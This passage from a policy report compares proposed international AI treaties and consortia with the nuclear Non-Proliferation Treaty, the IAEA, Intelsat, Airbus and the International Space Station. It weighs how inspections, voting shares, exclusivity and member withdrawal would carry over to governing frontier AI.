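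The Non-Proliferation Treaty could rely on the IAEA, which had existed since 1957. The earlier MIRI draft, published by If Anyone Builds It, notes that AI has no such body, so a treaty would have to create one. Belfield would develop his International AI Agency first, from the existing network of national AI safety institutes. Like the IAEA, it would help countries share in the technology's benefits as well as check for violations. That would give countries with no frontier developers a reason to support it.

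Until 1991, IAEA inspectors mostly checked what governments had declared. They sealed containers, installed cameras, and compared records with the material in storage. They aimed to notice if a "significant quantity" went missing, which is roughly enough for one bomb. The IAEA sets this at 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 8 kilograms of plutonium.

Iraq belonged to the treaty, and its declared material had passed these checks. After Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers, and they discovered a large secret programme to make bomb material. It relied heavily on electromagnetic separation, a method the United States had used during the Second World War and then largely abandoned. Some of the secret research had taken place at Tuwaitha, a site that inspectors had visited regularly.

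In 1997 the IAEA adopted a model Additional Protocol to close the gap. Governments that accept it must declare much more about their nuclear industry and let inspectors visit undeclared places at short notice and collect dust samples, which can contain traces of enriched uranium. More than 140 states have brought it into force, but it remains voluntary. Iran had not accepted it in 2002, when an exile group revealed an unfinished enrichment plant at Natanz. The centrifuges there were based on designs from Khan's network.

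An AI treaty could avoid one of the IAEA's early mistakes by giving inspectors access to undeclared sites from the beginning, as MIRI's proposed challenge inspections would. But in Iraq, inspectors got the access they needed only after the country had lost a war, and an AI treaty could not rely on a military defeat to secure access.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties, counting North Korea, whose withdrawal remains disputed. Only India, Israel, Pakistan and South Sudan have never joined. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. The treaty was not the only reason, because many countries felt safe under American protection, and the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan to stop their weapons work. But South Africa reversed course, dismantling six bombs and joining the treaty in 1991.

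Membership in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty also grew slowly. France and China did not join until 1992, 22 years after it took effect. Other members could accept the delay because both countries already had nuclear weapons. If a major AI power stayed out of a consortium for as many years, the other members would probably abandon the consortium long before that power joined.

The treaty also did little to slow the race between the countries that already had weapons. The world had fewer than 40,000 nuclear warheads in 1970 and about 70,000 in 1986. A similar AI treaty would stop new countries from building frontier AI while American and Chinese companies kept competing. That might satisfy a government worried mainly about terrorists or hostile small states. It would not help much if the main danger was a leading developer losing control of its own system, which MAGIC and the MIRI draft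 aim to prevent.

### How far are AI chips like uranium?

The 1946 consultants were hopeful about control because nobody could make nuclear explosives on a large scale without uranium. They admitted that control would be far harder if atomic energy could come from clay or iron. Belfield sees advanced chips as the equivalent bottleneck in AI, but he accepts that the analogy would be weaker if developers could spread a large training run across many sites.

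Chips are in some ways more like centrifuges than uranium, because chips and centrifuges can each do both permitted and forbidden work. But a centrifuge plant that makes bomb material leaves particles that a dust sample may reveal years later, while a finished training run leaves no such trace. Once the chips return to ordinary work, inspectors have only the operator's records, the electricity data and the model itself, if they can find it.

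The amount of uranium needed for a bomb is also fairly stable, and the IAEA has used the same significant quantities for decades. If those quantities had shrunk as fast as MIRI's researchers think compute requirements do, the IAEA's 25 kilograms would have fallen to 2.8 kilograms after two years and about 300 grams after four. Inspectors would soon have had to change their methods.

Theft is a much bigger problem with AI than with nuclear technology. Khan left the Netherlands with designs, and Pakistan still needed years to buy parts, build thousands of machines and produce enough uranium. Someone who stole model weights would have the finished product. At one byte per parameter, the weights of a trillion-parameter model would take up a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. An office connection of one gigabit per second could send them abroad in a little over two hours. Even if a shortage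 of chips limited the thief's use of the model, one employee like Khan could do much more damage in an AI project, and much faster.

Zaidi and Dafoe also stress that governments controlled and paid for early nuclear work, while private companies do most AI development. Private ownership does not by itself make control impossible. Power companies across Europe submit their fuel contracts to the Euratom agency, and many countries have private reactors under IAEA inspection. Those companies never planned to sell bombs, though, so the weapons ban had little effect on their business. A ban on more powerful models would stop AI companies from developing the products their investors are paying for.

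The Non-Proliferation Treaty's bargain would be harder to copy for the same reason. It offered peaceful nuclear energy to countries that gave up nuclear weapons, which have no civilian market. An AI treaty would offer access to existing models in return for giving up future ones, which might be worth far more. A high limit like MacAskill's would make this easier to accept because companies could keep improving their products for a while. Governments would have to be very frightened to agree to a limit as low as MIRI's.

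Zaidi and Dafoe identify another difference between nuclear weapons and AI, which may matter most to the United States and China. Once a country is sure it could retaliate after a surprise attack, extra nuclear weapons add little to its security. Zaidi and Dafoe see no such plateau for AI, so a government that is ahead may always want a larger lead. This could change if leaders became convinced that superintelligence would be as dangerous to its owner as to everyone else, but the case for that so far rests mostly on theory and laboratory tests. American and Soviet leaders continued their nuclear weapons programs in 1946 even though they knew what had happened to Hiroshima.

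## What do satellite, aircraft and space station agreements show?

Governments have built expensive technology together through the satellite operator Intelsat, the aircraft maker Airbus and the International Space Station, whereas nuclear agreements mostly limit what governments may do. Supporters of AI consortia cite Intelsat and Airbus as models. The space station is the best test of whether a joint project can survive a war that puts its two main partners on opposite sides.

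### The case for Intelsat

In Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), Rose Hadshar and MacAskill call Intelsat one of the most promising models for an international AGI project. They prefer it to the Manhattan Project and CERN in one respect, because they expect people to use AGI mainly for commerce, not war or science. But they do not claim that it is clearly better overall, or that an international AGI project is a good idea.

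These agreements are mainly evidence of how quickly a consortium can be set up and start operating. In May 1961 President Kennedy promised a worldwide satellite communications system in the same speech in which he proposed the Moon landing. Congress created the Communications Satellite Corporation (COMSAT), a private company with a public mandate, in August 1962. In August 1964 governments signed an interim agreement establishing Intelsat, which launched its first satellite in April 1965. By 1969 its satellites covered the world, in time to broadcast the Moon landing.

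The talks went quickly partly because few governments were involved. Within a month of the 1962 law, American officials had decided to keep out the United Nations and developing countries, since they expected the Soviet Union to cause delays and poorer countries to demand one vote each. The Europeans bargained as a bloc, and the United States brought in Canada, Japan and Australia as a counterweight. The negotiators left the hardest questions to a later, permanent agreement. American officials expected their technical lead to shrink, so they were willing to accept a smaller role later in return for control over the first decisions.

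Hadshar and MacAskill also stress that the United States could have acted alone. It shared the project to win over developing countries during the Cold War, and it expected little pressure from allies that had no comparable technology.

### How the American vote shrank

Members paid for the satellites according to quotas, which were based on estimates of how much each would use them, and received a return on their investment. The quotas were also their votes. The annex to the UK Treaty Series' *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) gives the United States 61%, Britain 8.4%, and France and West Germany 6.1% each. Newcomers could take at most 17% between them, reducing everyone else's quota in proportion, so the American share could not fall below about 50.6%. (Forethought prints the initial share as 60.1%, probably by mistake,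 because that figure would not have guaranteed a majority.)

Fourteen kinds of decision, including the type of satellite, the budget and large contracts, needed the American votes plus 12.5 points from other members. That is close to the 14.7 points the United States would need from others under MacAskill's plan if every share carried a vote. Canada, Australia and Japan together had only 8.5 points, so at least one European member had to agree. On certain urgent matters, the requirement fell to 8.5 points after 60 days without a decision, so the United States could then proceed with the support of those three alone. In practice, the members made most decisions unanimously.

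The permanent agreement, reprinted in the United Nations Treaty Series' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981), changed the balance considerably.

| | Interim agreement, 1964 | Permanent agreement, in force 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| American share of votes | 61%, with a floor of about 50.6% | At most 40% on the board |
| Major decisions | American votes plus 12.5 points, or 8.5 after 60 days on some matters | Two-thirds of the votes from at least four governors, or all governors except three |
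| Could the others outvote the United States? | No | Yes, if nearly all of them agreed |
| Manager | COMSAT | Intelsat's own staff, after COMSAT's contract ended in 1979 |
| Rival satellite systems | Preamble calls for a "single" system | Members must consult Intelsat first |

With 40% of the votes, the United States could still block a two-thirds majority. But the board had about 20 governors, and 17 of 20 could override the veto regardless of how many votes they held. By the mid-1980s the United States had lost even its ordinary veto because its share had fallen to 24%, according to Goodale's *The New Cable-TV Act*.

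Intelsat's amendment rule was even stronger. An amendment bound every member that had not left once two-thirds of the member states, together holding two-thirds of the investment, accepted it, or once 85% of the states did, regardless of investment. An AI consortium could use such a rule to lower its compute threshold without waiting for every parliament to approve the change. But a government that objected could leave Intelsat on three months' notice, and a country about to train a very powerful model might leave a consortium in the same way.

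Postponing the hard questions also led to delay. The interim agreement set a target of 1 January 1970 for a permanent one, which did not take effect until 12 February 1973, eight days before its own 18-month deadline for doing so. The old terms stayed in force meanwhile, so the delay did the United States little harm. MacAskill's proposed AGI project would also start with temporary rules. Its founders should decide in advance what happens if they miss the deadline for permanent ones, because the leading member could benefit from doing nothing.

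### A single system that was never compulsory

In the 1964 Intelsat negotiations, the Europeans wanted the freedom to set up other satellite systems if their national interest required it. *Pirates or Pioneers in Orbit?* (Schwartz, 1986) describes how the negotiators avoided settling the issue by putting the goal of a single system in the preamble, agreeing to reopen the question in about five years, and exchanging spoken assurances that members would use only Intelsat's satellites.

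The technical reason for a monopoly soon weakened. Planners had thought they might need 20 to 50 satellites in low orbits, with ground stations around the world to track them. Intelsat's first satellite showed that a satellite could stay above one point on the equator, and three such satellites could cover the globe. Other groups of countries could now afford their own systems.

When talks on the permanent agreement began in 1969, the United States proposed that members promise not to establish, join or use any other system for international public traffic. France led the opposition. The Americans had weakened their own position by planning separate satellites for use at home. The resulting compromise, Article XIV, set different duties for different systems:

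- **International public services.** The member had to consult Intelsat first. All the members, with one vote each, then judged whether the system would interfere with Intelsat's signals, cause it "significant economic harm" or hinder direct links between members.
- **Domestic services.** Intelsat could comment only on technical interference.
- **Military systems.** The agreement did not apply.

Intelsat had six months to give a non-binding recommendation on a separate international system. According to Schwartz, it had reviewed six such systems by 1986 and cleared all of them. The applicants usually argued that Intelsat would not have carried the traffic anyway. A consortium that accepted the same argument for outside training runs would approve almost any run by a company that had never meant to work for it.

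US control over rocket launches protected Intelsat's monopoly better than Article XIV did. From 1965 the US government refused to help launch rival commercial systems. France and West Germany needed an American rocket to launch their Symphonie satellite in 1974, and Washington agreed on condition that they not use it commercially. European governments responded by developing their own launcher, Ariane, which first flew in 1979 and launched their first regional communications satellite in 1983. Denying AI chips to outsiders could similarly lead them to develop their own.

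### The strongest member opens the door

Intelsat charged every user the same price for the same type of service, so its busy Atlantic routes helped pay for quiet routes to poor countries. A rival could serve only the busy routes and charge less. Between March 1983 and May 1984, five companies applied for American permission to offer this kind of service.

President Reagan (1984), in *Presidential Determination No. 85-2*, declared that satellite systems separate from Intelsat were "required in the national interest". In July 1985 the US communications regulator conditionally approved them for television links and private company networks, but did not let them connect to the public telephone network. The government promised to consult Intelsat, as Article XIV required, but had already made clear that it would not consider itself bound by a negative opinion if it had consulted in good faith.

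Intelsat's members could expel a state that broke the agreement, but Schwartz thought they were unlikely to expel the United States because that would badly damage Intelsat. An AI consortium with most of its data centres in one country would have the same difficulty expelling that country.

Fibre-optic cables took much of the telephone traffic from satellites in the 1990s. In 2000 the US Congress passed a law calling for Intelsat's full privatisation, according to *Intelsat Privatization and the Implementation of the ORBIT Act* (2004), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO. On 18 July 2001 Intelsat transferred nearly all its assets to a company in Bermuda and lost its tax exemption and other treaty privileges, according to GAO's *Historical Tax Treatment of INTELSAT*.

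The governments kept a small organisation, ITSO, to make sure the company continued to serve the public. They also wanted to protect the orbital positions that Intelsat had used on their behalf. ITSO's *Report of the DG on the Amended Article XII(c)(ii)* (2026) records that the governments have lost several of these positions in recent years. In the latest case, a treaty amendment meant to protect such positions was four days from taking effect when the national authority that had registered the position asked to cancel it. If an AI consortium sold its models to a private company, its members could similarly struggle to enforce the promises made at the sale.

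### Does the comparison with AGI hold?

Hadshar and MacAskill acknowledge several differences between satellites and AGI. The military stakes of AGI are higher, governments are less involved in developing it, and the United States depends on its allies for chipmaking. They think this dependence could make a joint project more attractive to Washington, but they accept that allies with more leverage might hold out for better terms and slow the negotiations.

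The military difference between Intelsat and an AGI project weakens the comparison more than its proponents allow. Intelsat's members were not racing to build a weapon, and their armed forces could launch separate satellites without breaking the agreement. The interim agreement also excluded inventions relating to rockets, which resembled missiles, from the technology that members shared. In an AGI project, the same model might write software, plan cyberattacks and do AI research, so exempting military systems would exempt the work that members' rivals fear most. Without that exemption, members would have to promise not to build separate military systems, a commitment Intelsat never obtained.

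Several American companies also already sell frontier AI and would have to give up an existing business, whereas the telephone company AT&T had not yet built the satellite network it wanted when Congress acted in 1962. Intelsat also needed less money. Its members expected to spend $200 million on the first system, or about $2 billion today. Abecassis and colleagues put the cost of the computing cluster behind this year's leading training run at nearly three times that.

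Hadshar and MacAskill's most useful argument is that a joint project can influence which technology gets adopted. AT&T favoured satellites in medium orbits, which needed expensive ground stations and would mostly have served rich countries. The US government preferred high orbits, where simpler stations could serve everyone, and Intelsat adopted them. A joint AI project could similarly choose a safer design. But high orbits also turned out to be commercially attractive, and safer AI that was slower or less capable would not be. The project could keep using it only if nobody else could sell the less safe alternative.

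Intelsat is good evidence that allies can found a joint project in a few years and share votes unequally. It kept a near-monopoly for over a decade, but mainly while the United States wanted one and controlled the rockets. A monopoly that long might be enough if a consortium needs exclusivity only for a short, dangerous period, but it is much too short if making superintelligence safe takes several decades, as MIRI's researchers fear.

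### Airbus and the country that left

In September 1967 the British, French and West German governments agreed to develop the A300, a wide-body airliner for short routes. American manufacturers dominated the market. Britain and France would each do 37.5% of the work and West Germany 25%.

Britain withdrew in April 1969. Its government doubted that the aircraft would sell, and the engine maker Rolls-Royce was concentrating on an American airliner. Hawker Siddeley, the British firm designing the wings, stayed on as a subcontractor, using its own money and a West German loan. France and West Germany signed a new agreement in May 1969, and their manufacturers founded Airbus Industrie in December 1970. A Spanish company joined in 1971.

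The A300 entered service in 1974. In the following years Airbus went well over a year without selling an aircraft. Its fortunes improved when the American carrier Eastern Air Lines tried four A300s for six months and then ordered 23 in 1978. Britain returned in January 1979, when British Aerospace took a 20% share, roughly half of what Britain had given up. Airbus first made an operating profit around 1990, and in 2003 it delivered more airliners than Boeing for the first time.

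Airbus had no exclusivity clause. State-owned European airlines continued to buy from Boeing, and British Airways ordered Boeing 757s while Britain was preparing to rejoin Airbus. Airbus had to attract customers with its aircraft and prices. This took a long time but gave its partners a reason to improve both.

Airbus Industrie's work shares were politically useful but expensive. Each partner was both an owner and a supplier, so it could gain by charging more for its parts. Special cargo planes carried aircraft sections across Europe for final assembly. The partners did not merge the business into a single company until 2001.

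### The subsidy fight with the United States

European governments paid for much of Airbus's early development with "launch aid", loans that manufacturers repaid from sales and might not repay in full if an aircraft sold poorly. Boeing objected that no bank would lend on those terms. The Europeans replied that American military and space research gave Boeing billions of dollars in indirect help.

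In 1992 the two sides agreed to limit both kinds of support. Governments could lend at most 33% of the cost of developing a new airliner, and manufacturers had to repay the money within 17 years. Indirect support could not exceed 3% of the industry's annual civil turnover. Either side could leave with a year's notice.

In October 2004, a year after Airbus overtook Boeing, the United States announced it was leaving the agreement and brought a case against the EU at the WTO. The EU disputed the withdrawal and filed its own case the same day. Both sides won large parts of their cases. In 2019 WTO arbitrators allowed the United States to retaliate against $7.5 billion of European trade a year, the largest award in WTO history. A year later they allowed the EU to retaliate against $4 billion of American trade. The American tariffs covered wine, cheese and Scotch whisky as well as aircraft.

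In June 2021 the two sides suspended the tariffs for five years and agreed to work together against unfair competition from countries such as China. Airbus and Boeing had both launched new aircraft in the nearly 17 years since the first complaint, so the cases did little to stop the support while it mattered.

The 1992 agreement failed in much the same way as Intelsat's single system. The United States kept to a limit while its industry was ahead and abandoned it once a rival was winning. An AI treaty would be vulnerable to the same reversal and would need a way to resolve it much faster than a 17-year dispute.

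### What an "Airbus for AI" would inherit

In *Airbus for AI*, Tan, Jackson and colleagues (2025) propose that middle powers such as Canada, Germany, Japan and Spain combine their national AI projects in a Public AI Company. The company would train models and sell access to them, and national bodies would adapt the models to local languages and run them in local data centres. A commentary in the Taipei Times (2025) supports the plan and recommends that governments expand an existing non-profit service that gives the public access to open models.

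The blueprint for bridge powers by Abecassis and colleagues also cites Airbus, but Tan and colleagues are more specific about how to start. They would begin with two laboratories, ten people and about 100,000 GPU-hours, costing roughly $150,000. On H100s, that would provide about 1.4×10^23 FLOP, less than a hundredth of the compute used to train GPT-4. This is enough to adapt existing open models but not to train a frontier model. The company would build demand for the adapted models before attempting larger training runs.

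Tan and colleagues' proposal is a sensible response to the A300's early failure to sell. They point out that ChatGPT had about 80% of the world's consumer chatbot market in July 2025, while Mistral's chatbot had less than 4% even in France. They also want leaders to make decisions on commercial grounds, with no permanent national quotas, and to plan an orderly shutdown in case the company fails. Rejecting permanent quotas is an important departure from the Airbus model, which had fixed work shares for decades.

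Britain helped found Airbus, withdrew, and later returned with a smaller share. The short history that has Britain joining "later" leaves out this episode, which is the most instructive one. Airbus survived Britain's withdrawal because the firm with the essential skills kept working for it. An AI partnership could prepare for a similar loss by signing long contracts directly with the laboratories and data centres, so that an election in one country did not end the project. Britain's smaller share was a fair penalty that did not discourage it from coming back.

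Airbus could lose money for years and still recover because a good airliner can sell for decades. An AI company would have less time. If training costs grow as Abecassis and colleagues project, a partnership that took two years to train its first model would need nearly six times its original budget to match the frontier, and it would have to pay again for the next model. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that middle powers cannot match the United States or China across the whole industry and should not try to be self-sufficient. On that view, a partnership would do better to aim for models good enough to give its members a choice of supplier.

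Europe's own project has started slowly. According to the Centre for Future Generations' *Frontier AI initiative*, France, Germany and the European Commission planned to launch a European Frontier AI Initiative in the first quarter of 2026. The similarly named European Future AI Initiative, with seven states, followed in December.

Public funding might also provoke the United States. A WTO case like the one against Airbus would be hard to bring, because the WTO's subsidy agreement covers goods and access to a model over the internet is probably a service. But the United States could act more quickly by raising tariffs or restricting sales of the American chips the partnership depended on, whereas Boeing never had that kind of leverage over Airbus.

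### The space station's separate pieces

In 1984 President Reagan asked NASA to build a space station within a decade, and in 1988 Canada, Japan and several European countries signed an agreement to join. Costs rose, and in June 1993 the US House of Representatives came within one vote of cancelling the project. Later that year the partners invited Russia to join. Russia had long experience of running space stations, and the US also wanted to keep Russian rocket engineers in civilian work so they would not sell their skills to countries building missiles.

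Fifteen governments signed a new space station agreement in January 1998 to replace the one from 1988. A separate arrangement signed the same day let them begin work before their parliaments ratified the agreement. The first module reached orbit that November, more than two years before the agreement took effect in March 2001. An AI consortium could also start inspections or joint research provisionally, although an exclusivity clause might need new national laws before it could bind companies.

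The agreement leaves each partner in control of its own part of the station:

| Question | Rule |
|---|---|
| Who has jurisdiction over a module? | The partner that registered it |
| Where does an invention made on board count as made? | In the territory of the partner that registered the module |
| Who decides whether the use of a module is peaceful? | The partner that provided it |
| Who leads? | The United States, with the partners seeking consensus |
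| How does a partner leave? | With one year's notice |

If a joint AI project followed these rules, France and the United States would each decide what happened in the data centres they supplied. Governments would find this easy to accept, but it would give them almost no protection from each other. The United States could declare its own use of a model safe, just as a space station partner judges whether its own module is used for peaceful purposes.

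### What happened after 2022

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the head of its space agency repeatedly suggested that Russia might abandon the International Space Station or let it fall. He lost his job that July, on the same day that NASA and the Russian agency agreed to carry each other's crews. An American flew on a Russian Soyuz that September, and a Russian flew on a SpaceX capsule two weeks later.

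Russia announced in the same month as the crew deal that it would leave the International Space Station after 2024, but in 2023 it committed to stay until 2028. The other partners had committed to 2030. American and Russian crews were still sharing flights in 2025.

Other joint projects ended quickly. The European Space Agency broke off its Mars rover mission with Russia months before the planned launch, and Russia stopped launching Soyuz rockets from French Guiana. Those projects were easier to separate than the station, where neither half could work alone. The American side supplies much of the Russian side's electricity, and the Russian side has provided most of the thrust that keeps the station in orbit.

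An AI project could try to recreate that dependence with split keys and chip licences, but model weights, unlike a space station, can be copied. A member that left with a copy of the weights and had its own chips would still have a working model.

The station also shows that excluding a country can lead it to build its own. In 2011 Congress barred NASA from using its funds to work with China bilaterally without special approval. China began assembling its own station in 2021 and finished the basic structure the following year. A second space station does not harm the first, but a strict AI consortium exists to prevent a second superintelligence project outside its rules.

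### Comparing the three

| | Intelsat | Airbus | International Space Station |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 5 years from first agreement to global service | 7 years from first agreement to first airline service; over 20 to profit | 10 years from first agreement to first module; assembly largely complete in 2011 |
| Cost | First system estimated at $200 million; members earned returns | Large repayable loans from governments | About €100 billion over 30 years, by European estimates, with little revenue |
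| Exclusivity | Strong in practice until the 1980s, weak in law | None | None |
| Political crises | Adapted when Beijing replaced Taiwan as China's member in 1976–77; lost its monopoly to competition | Survived Britain's exit and the subsidy dispute | Survived the invasion of Ukraine |

Intelsat was fastest partly because the United States had the technology, most of the votes and a reason to hurry. But this dominance also meant that Intelsat's exclusivity could last only as long as the United States wanted it. MacAskill's plan would give the United States a similar position, so the project would start quickly, but its monopoly would depend on continued American support. The other members could reduce that risk by demanding control over some of the chips and data centres before the project began, when their contribution to the supply chain would give them the most leverage.

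Airbus and the space station lasted longer, but neither required its members to stop competing. France could buy American airliners, and Russia could launch its own satellites. A consortium with an exclusivity clause would have to keep its members together while forbidding something they increasingly wanted to do, and none of these three projects did that for more than about two decades.
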